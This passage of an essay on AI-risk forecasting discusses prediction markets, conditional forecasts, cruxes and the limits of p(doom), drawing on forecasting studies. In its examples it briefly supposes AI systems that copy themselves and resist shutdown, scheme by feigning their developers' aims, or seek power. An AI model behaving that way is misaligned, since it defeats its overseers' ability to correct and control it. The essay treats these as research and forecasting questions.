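The treaty lowers the risk in both kinds of world. But governments mostly sign it when they are frightened, so eight in nine of the worlds with a treaty have warning signs, compared with two in eleven of the worlds without one. The conditional probabilities are therefore

- risk given a treaty = 8/9 × 30% + 1/9 × 5% ≈ 27%
- risk given no treaty = 2/11 × 40% + 9/11 × 10% ≈ 15%

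A forecaster who knew every number in the table would correctly put the risk at 27% with the treaty and 15% without it. A government that subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that the treaty adds 12 percentage points of risk. The same reasoning would suggest that hospitals are dangerous, because people in hospital die more often than people at home.

To estimate the treaty's effect, we have to keep the mix of worlds the same. If governments signed in every world, the risk would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. If they never signed, it would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. The treaty therefore lowers the risk by 7.5 percentage points on average. Statisticians write P(doom | treaty) for the 27% and P(doom | do(treaty)) for the 17.5%, where "do" means that somebody imposes the treaty regardless of circumstances.

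A survey can get closer to the second number by asking separately about worlds with and without warning signs, or by telling respondents to assume that governments signed for reasons unrelated to the danger. The first method works only if the survey's writers know which circumstances matter.

### Betting on policies

Some people prefer to have traders estimate the effect, since traders lose money when they are wrong. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, £1 if an event happens, so a price of 15p suggests a probability of about 15%. In a conditional market, everyone gets their money back unless a stated event, such as the signing of a treaty, happens first.

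The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use pairs of these markets to make decisions. A company's board could compare the share price that traders expect if it fires the chief executive with the price they expect if it doesn't. Hanson calls the idea "futarchy" when governments use it. People vote on what they want, and the government uses the markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve it. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would die out, so markets about AI would have to pay out based on something else, such as the damage from AI accidents. Such bets could also tie up traders' money for years, and traders would want some return for that.

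But even if a market could settle on catastrophe itself, it would price catastrophe at 27p with the treaty above and 15p without it. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes this objection in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. A real market using internet points implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Some of that gap was presumably the danger of NATO and Russian planes shooting at each other. But a no-fly zone would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought and might do other dangerous things.

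Promising to do whatever the market recommends can fail to fix this, as Dynomight shows in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Whichever coin has the higher price gets flipped, and people who bet on the other get their money back. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B if they may learn which side it always lands on before the market closes. They will win if that side is heads, and if it is tails, coin B's price will collapse, coin A will be flipped instead, and they will get a refund.

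Bolton Bailey tried this on the betting site Manifold, promising to reveal coin B's nature a day before closing. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B's price soon rose to 90%.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that such prices are badly biased, but says the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price and before anyone decides. An organisation can avoid this by announcing exactly when it will decide, letting insiders trade, and treating "wait" as a separate option. For the treaty, this would mean opening the market once everyone knows whether the warning signs have appeared. If they have, the prices should be 30p with a treaty and 40p without, and the government would sign.

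*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that this isn't enough, because traders never all have the same information and the market's decision reveals some of what others know. Suppose a bailout would soften a possible financial crisis. If the market approved the bailout, everyone would learn that other traders expected a crisis. Contracts that depend on approval would therefore trade at prices that reflect this expectation, which could make the market reject a bailout that would help. The market could wrongly reject an AI treaty for the same reason. The bias would be worst when information is scattered among many people, which is when a market should be most useful.

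A commenter on Dynomight's post thought the distortion mostly affects options that are unlikely to win. Traders lose little by overpaying for those options because they expect a refund, but anyone who thinks an option that is about to win is overpriced has a reason to sell. If so, a market might still lead to a good choice even though many of its prices are wrong. Hanson hopes to settle such questions with laboratory experiments.

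### Tossing a coin

The most reliable solution is to make some decisions at random, as in a medical trial. In markets whose prices determine the decision, traders always do best by reporting their true beliefs only if every option has some chance of being chosen, according to a 2011 theorem by Chen and colleagues described in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021). But the organisation must then sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out.

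Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the organisation decides however it likes. On 20, it tosses a coin to decide and the bets count. Hanson, in *Decision Selection Bias*, prefers to reject at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, since failing to make a good change usually costs less than making a bad one. A reader asked whether the bets would then have to count only when the rejection was random. For the treaty, they would:

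| How the bets work | Price with a treaty | Price without | Apparent effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments decide as usual | 27p | 15p | Up 12 points |
| 5% of treaties fail at random; all bets count | 27p | 16p | Up 11 points |
| The same, but bets on "no treaty" count only if one failed at random | 27p | 37p | Down 9 points |
| A coin toss decides, and only then do bets count | 17.5p | 25p | Down 7.5 points |

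Random rejection gives a larger estimate of the treaty's effect than the coin toss because it includes only worlds where governments wanted to sign, and most of those worlds are dangerous.

However, manipulating the market is cheap if bets rarely count. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, officials choose between contractors at random 1% of the time and otherwise usually pick whichever has the higher market price. A bad contractor who bids up its own price would win the contract about 79% of the time and lose its bets only 0.5% of the time. It could stake up to about 160 times the contract's value and still expect to profit. An AI company could do the same to defeat a rule it disliked.

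Governments won't decide at random whether to sign a treaty, but they could randomise smaller things, such as which AI companies inspectors visit first, and learn whether inspections reduce security failures. They would still have to judge how much a reduction in security failures would lower the risk of catastrophe.

### Small differences

Suppose researchers could observe many copies of a world where the risk was about 20%. To measure that risk to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, they would need about 6,000 copies. To measure the difference between two policies with the same precision, they would need about 24,000, half under each policy. A one-point margin is small compared with a risk of 20%, but it is as large as the effect of a project that lowers the risk by one point, so the measurement would barely show whether such a project helps.

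Forecasters have only one world, but their errors at least tend to go in the same direction. Someone who is too gloomy about the risk without a treaty is probably too gloomy about the risk with one, and when they subtract, much of the error cancels. If each estimate has a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, the typical error in the difference is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

If the error in each risk estimate has a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in the difference between them has a standard deviation of 7.1 points when the errors are unrelated and 2.2 points when their correlation is 0.9. So a forecaster may well estimate the difference more accurately than either risk, but still not accurately enough to judge a difference of one point.

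A randomised trial gave forecasters a chance to show how well they judge effects. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to do laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use language models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had 77 people predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. Their median predictions were:

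| | Internet only | With language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The actual difference was small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters predicted the internet-only result almost exactly, while the virologists were off by more than 20 points. Yet the two groups' predictions imply similar effects, both much too large. The groups were small, but predicting the level accurately didn't guarantee predicting the effect accurately. The trial also doesn't show how much newer models help.

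People overestimate effects in other fields too. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed predictions by 640 professionals and found them no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that across 66 projects with known results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to which effects were larger. Expertise in the field didn't help, and confident forecasters were less accurate. If the same is true of AI safety, a funder could use averaged forecasts to rank projects, but should expect each to achieve less than people predict.

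### Which way does it go?

For some policies, even the direction of the effect is in doubt. Suppose one country pauses its most advanced AI work. If other countries slow down as well, the risk falls by 4 percentage points. If the work moves to less careful countries, the risk rises by 3 points. When q is the chance that the work moves, the expected change in risk is

3q − 4(1 − q) = 7q − 4

The pause is worthwhile on these grounds only if q is below 4/7, or about 57%. If q is 50%, the pause lowers the risk by half a point on average. A project that reliably lowered the risk by half a point would have the same expected effect, but the government should treat the two differently, because only the pause's effect depends on something worth finding out first. If the government could find out in advance whether the work would move, it could pause only when that would help, and so lower the risk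 by 0.5 × 4 = 2 points on average.

The government might also change the policy instead of studying it, for example by starting the pause only when named rivals agree to join. This would keep the 4-point gain and avoid most of the harm. No one could tell from the average effect alone that such a change is worth making, so an estimate should include how likely a policy is to backfire, and how.

Past export controls and where researchers are willing to live would be evidence about whether a pause would send AI development abroad, but a person's p(doom) would not.

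### Are these estimates any more reliable?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that p(doom) rests on no suitable past cases, no good theory and no relevant track record. The same objections apply to estimates of how much a policy changes the risk of extinction. These estimates are even harder to check in one way, because if governments sign a treaty, nobody will see what would have happened without it. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, faced this problem when it tried to improve judgements about how history might have gone differently. It couldn't re-run history, so it had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

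But some errors that ruin an estimate of a risk do little harm to an estimate of a policy's proportional effect on it. If the biology experts' figures were all three times too high, the true risk in the influenza scenario would be about 0.42%, falling to 0.13% with safeguards. The safeguards would still remove about two-thirds of the risk. That would be enough to compare them with another way of reducing the same risk, but not to decide how much they are worth, which depends on how many percentage points they remove.

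Researchers can also test parts of an effect, as Active Site did in a trial. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 9 raised theirs, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them what they would think if a later trial found that language models raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. The median estimate was then 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in success rate would roughly double the original estimate of 0.3%. More trials could show whether models ever provide such a gain. Forecasters would still have to judge how much a gain in laboratory skill raises the risk of an epidemic, because that depends on how many people want to cause one and what else stops them. The objections to p(doom) apply in full to that judgement.

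## Would questions about specific disagreements tell us more?

A crux is a question whose answer changes someone's view of a larger question. Whether language models help novices in a laboratory was a crux for the forecasters who lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic after Active Site's trial. People who disagree about p(doom) could look for cruxes instead of comparing their overall probabilities.

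A crux helps someone make a decision only if they learn the answer before they have to decide. The answer should also have a real chance of changing their estimate, which rules out alarming events that almost certainly won't happen. And the estimate has to change enough to affect what they do.

### What is an answer worth?

In the earlier example, the restriction on AI development costs 20 units and halves the risk of a catastrophe costing 1,000, so it is worthwhile only when that risk is above 4%. An official who puts the risk at 3% would therefore reject the restriction.

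A laboratory is about to test whether an AI system can copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. The official thinks there is a 20% chance that it can. If it can, the official would put the risk at 11%, and if it can't, at 1%. These figures are consistent with an overall risk of 3%, because 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1% = 3%.

An official who waits for the result will restrict AI only if the system passes the test. The restriction is then worth 0.5 × 0.11 × 1,000 − 20 = 35 units. The system has a 20% chance of passing, so the value of information is 0.2 × 35 = 7 units. The official should wait for the test if waiting and testing together cost less than 7 units.

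The Forecasting Research Institute published two studies in 2024 that also scored questions by their "value of information", but it used the phrase for how far an answer would move a person's beliefs, whatever the person then did. Uncertainty about an event with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero when someone is certain and highest at 50%. Let q be the chance that the answer is yes, and let p₁ and p₀ be the person's estimates after a yes and after a no. The share of uncertainty that the answer removes, on average, is

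1 − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]/H(p)

Three officials considering the same restriction show how different the two measures are:

| Risk now | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Uncertainty removed | Value to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20% | 11% | 1% | 15% | 7 units |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 25% | 3.7% | None |
| 3.9% | 50% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1 unit |

The official who starts at 30% learns a good deal about the risk from the answer, but should restrict AI whatever it is. Whether the official who starts at 3.9% should restrict AI depends on the answer, even though that official learns almost nothing about the risk from it.

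### Eight weeks of argument

In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an attempt to find the cruxes behind a very large disagreement. For eight weeks in 2023, eleven sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and eleven experts who were worried about AI debated whether it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

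The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later presented the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration in a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

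The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The best at narrowing the gap was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These are the forecasts of a typical pair:

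| | Sceptic | Worried expert |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% |

The gap between the two people will widen to about 30 percentage points if testers reach this conclusion and narrow to about 19 if they don't. The researchers gave the conclusion a probability between the two people's estimates and found that learning the answer should narrow the gap by about one point, or 5%, on average.

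The effect is so small partly because a person's two conditional estimates have to average out to their present one. If both people had given the conclusion the same probability, the expected gap would not have changed. It shrinks only because the worried expert thinks bad news is more likely than the sceptic does. A crux therefore can't be expected to narrow the gap much between two people who expect the same things over the next few years but disagree about what happens afterwards.

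Both the sceptics and the worried group thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within a thousand years. But the median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

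The groups also had different cruxes. The sceptics' best crux was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The worried group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The answer to that second question would remove 2.4% of the median worried expert's uncertainty, less than the 3.7% in the example of the official who starts at 30%, and wouldn't move the median sceptic at all. It is reasonable to learn from the opinions of people one trusts, but a question about those opinions doesn't reveal what would change them.

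Some popular topics were poor cruxes for both groups. The median person in each wouldn't change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them. An agreed theoretical solution to the alignment problem would cut the worried group's median from 25% to 2% but wouldn't change the sceptics' median. The worried group gave such a solution only a 5% chance by 2030.

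Even the best crux was hard to word. A reader of Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether an AI would count if it started new copies of itself when somebody switched one off, or only if it broke into secure private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two people who understood the question differently could agree that the answer was yes and still draw different conclusions.

The study measured changes in belief, but at least one participant thought the disagreement didn't matter for policy. This sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A better estimate within that range wouldn't change the response this person favours.

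### Can interviews produce better questions?

Perhaps the gap would have closed further if the participants had found better cruxes. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to look for them. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that probability, usually one by 2030, another by 2050 and another by 2070. The result is a "conditional tree", which branches at each event and ends each branch with a separate probability of extinction. The researchers offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions.

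A team of writers turned the ideas into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick answers to choose a smaller set to consider for about 20 minutes each. The researchers then compared thirteen questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen beat every popular question. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions removed nine times as much uncertainty on average as the popular ones.

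| Question | Due by | Uncertainty removed for the average superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, with experts then judging that the world's response hasn't helped? | 2050 | 6.3% |
| Do AI systems keep many people from their money, votes, travel, internet or housing? | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Does revenue from deep learning double every two years? | 2030 | 1.7% |
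| Popular question: does an AI pass the Turing test in a well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor? | 2030 | 0.3% |

The ranking is shaky because so few people produced it. The 3.6% figure for the question about money and votes comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. The quick screening was unreliable too. As a check, the researchers kept one low-scoring question about whether AI would buy goods and services by itself, and experts later ranked it second among the questions due by 2030.

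The superforecasters preferred questions about visible harm, while the experts also cared about alignment. The experts' top question was whether the world would still lack a capable and aligned AGI in 2070, and knowing the answer would remove nearly 15% of their uncertainty. But a government deciding this decade whether to restrict AI can't wait until 2070. A question that resolves by 2030 could be far more useful to it, even if the answer removes only 1% of the uncertainty.

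Several answers together can change an estimate much more than one can. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four warnings: the million deaths, the lost access to money and votes, developers shutting down an AI for seeking power, and experts concluding that someone could soon make a pathogen capable of causing extinction. The group's estimate of the risk would be about 11 times as high if all four came true, and about two-thirds lower if none did.

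Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the best questions to the public. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that forecasters can also take someone else's tree and fill in their own probabilities. If the result differs from their usual p(doom), the tree may include something they had overlooked or leave out something important.

### Asking for a policy

Instead of asking for each other's p(doom), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests, people should ask for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a commenter answers that if AGI needs systems many times larger than today's, the minimum is a permanent worldwide halt that America and China enforce through a military treaty. If a training run costing less than $50 million is enough to produce AGI, the commenter says, perhaps no policy would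 work. The commenter's answer depends on how much computing power AGI needs, which a p(doom) would not have shown.

Another commenter asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant, since it could be a treaty, a rule from American regulators, or a plan magically put into the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 laboratories. The same commenter worried that asking for a single sufficient policy draws attention to dramatic measures, when several modest ones might be enough together. Someone replied that a package of measures is also a policy. That seems right, though the question may still make people think of one big measure.

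It is also unclear how much risk a "sufficient" policy may leave. One critic couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wanted the probability of extinction to be 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which involves strong international cooperation. Two people who agreed with all of Greenblatt's figures could still disagree about whether Plan A is sufficient, if one would accept a 10% risk and the other no more than 1%.

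One reader found this complaint unhelpful, comparing it to asking how to fix a door, being told to replace the hinge, and objecting that a new hinge only has a certain probability of working. Another replied that doors are much easier than the future, and imagined asking in 1875, 1920 or 1945 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. It would have been more sensible to ask which policies best supported peace, and how.

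The answer "nothing" is also ambiguous, because it could come from someone who thinks the danger is small or from someone who thinks humanity is beyond help. Naming the actor and the acceptable risk would fix most of this. For example, one could ask what the American government could do by itself to bring the risk below 5%. Amodei and Lifland would probably give different answers, because they disagree about how much America can achieve alone.

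Discussing concrete policies can also reveal agreement. One commenter argued with someone about the value of free speech and got nowhere. When they discussed which mechanisms they wanted on social media, they found that they wanted much the same ones. People with very different p(doom)s might likewise support stronger security at AI companies.

### Asking what would change the number

Another suggestion in the same discussion is to skip the number and ask people directly for their cruxes with the question "What would change your p(doom)?" Some people will struggle to answer, and others may say only that they would follow the experts they trust, as many participants in the 2023 project might have. It could be easier for them to say what has already changed their estimate. The three worried experts who became more hopeful when policymakers took notice of AI evidently thought that governments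 could reduce the risk, and an interviewer could then ask them which actions would help.

One commenter who works on preventing AI takeover prefers to think about the risk under stated facts and safeguards. The facts might include whether AI systems turn out to scheme, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing their own. The safeguards might include a responsible company with a three-year lead over its rivals. Suppose Priya and Tom both accept these figures:

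| | No lead | Three-year lead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems scheme | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| They don't | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

Priya and Tom both think a three-year lead is as likely as not, whether or not AI systems scheme, so the risk averages 45% with scheming and 7% without it. Priya puts the chance of scheming at 80%, so her total is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 7% ≈ 37%. Tom puts it at 20%, so his total is about 15%. They agree on all four conditional risks and disagree only about how likely scheming is, which researchers can investigate with experiments. The answer also matters in practice because a three-year lead reduces the risk five times as much if AI systems scheme.

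Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, wanted questions simple enough for a cocktail party and settled on five:

- When will AI transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did?
- With no further regulation, how likely is it that people gradually lose power to AI before 2050?
- Does the main danger come from people misusing AI, or from AI systems themselves?
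- How heavily should the government regulate future AI?
- Should the leading companies have to release their models for anyone to use?

Two people with the same p(doom) could disagree about releasing powerful models to everyone. One might oppose it because they worry about misuse, while the other might support it because they worry more about a few companies gaining too much power. The answers to the questions about regulation and releasing models give people's policy views directly, so nobody has to guess them from a probability. But none of the five questions covers what would change a person's mind, so they are better for identifying disagreements than for resolving them.

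### One bit of information

*In partial defence of p(doom)* supports using the number to open a conversation. It recommends then asking an open-ended "why?" and spending the rest of the conversation on reasons rather than numbers. It adds that Geoffrey Hinton's high estimate gives people a reason to look at the arguments, because pioneers of a field rarely regret their life's work.

A low number doesn't show that someone is unfamiliar with the arguments, though. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 project spent dozens of hours on them, could explain them well and still gave probabilities far below 1%. Explaining the basics to them would have wasted everyone's time. As with other people, it would have been useful to ask them why they held their view, which doesn't require asking for a probability first.

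Liron Shapira, who asks his podcast guests for their p(doom), says the answer may give only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. He mainly wants to know whether a guest is between 10% and 90% or very confident either way. He agrees that if everyone were in that range, arguing over 30% versus 70% would waste time, but says more than a third of his guests are outside it. If exactly a third were, learning whether a guest is inside or outside the range would provide 0.92 bits, so his estimate is about right.

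Shapira's best example is the debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball. According to Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), they argued over whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark wanted the ban and put p(doom) above 90%, while Ball opposed it and put p(doom) below 0.1%. Shapira thinks these figures explain most of their disagreement over policy.

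The figures alone could produce that difference. If a ban halved the risk, it would remove at least 45 percentage points by Tegmark's estimate and at most 0.05 points by Ball's. Given the costs in the example of the three officials, Tegmark should support the ban and Ball should oppose it, even if they had the same values and opinion of governments.

But Ball has other reasons. He told Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, and that the use of AI for bioweapons research is a real threat. He also worries about the power that AI companies worth $50 trillion would have. Yet he thinks that a democratic government is meant to react to what the public wants, and that people are wrong to get so angry when it isn't proactive. Someone with that view of government could oppose a preemptive ban even if they put the chance of doom at 5% or 20%. According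 to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the debate also covered the risks of one country banning superintelligence alone. A person could reject the ban for that reason while thinking doom quite likely.

People's views on policy may also influence their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. People who distrust regulation have a motive to find the arguments for doom weak, and people who distrust technology companies have a motive to find them strong. The estimate and the policy would then be correlated even though the estimate wasn't the reason for the policy. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* suggests another reason many machine learning researchers do little about the danger. They mostly seem to assume that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence, rather than confidently believing that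 the odds are low.

A simple way to find out is to ask each debater what he would support if he accepted the other's figure. If Ball would back the ban at 90% and Tegmark would drop it at 0.1%, their disagreement depends on the probability, and they should argue about that. If Ball would still oppose the ban, they should discuss whether it would work and what governments are for.
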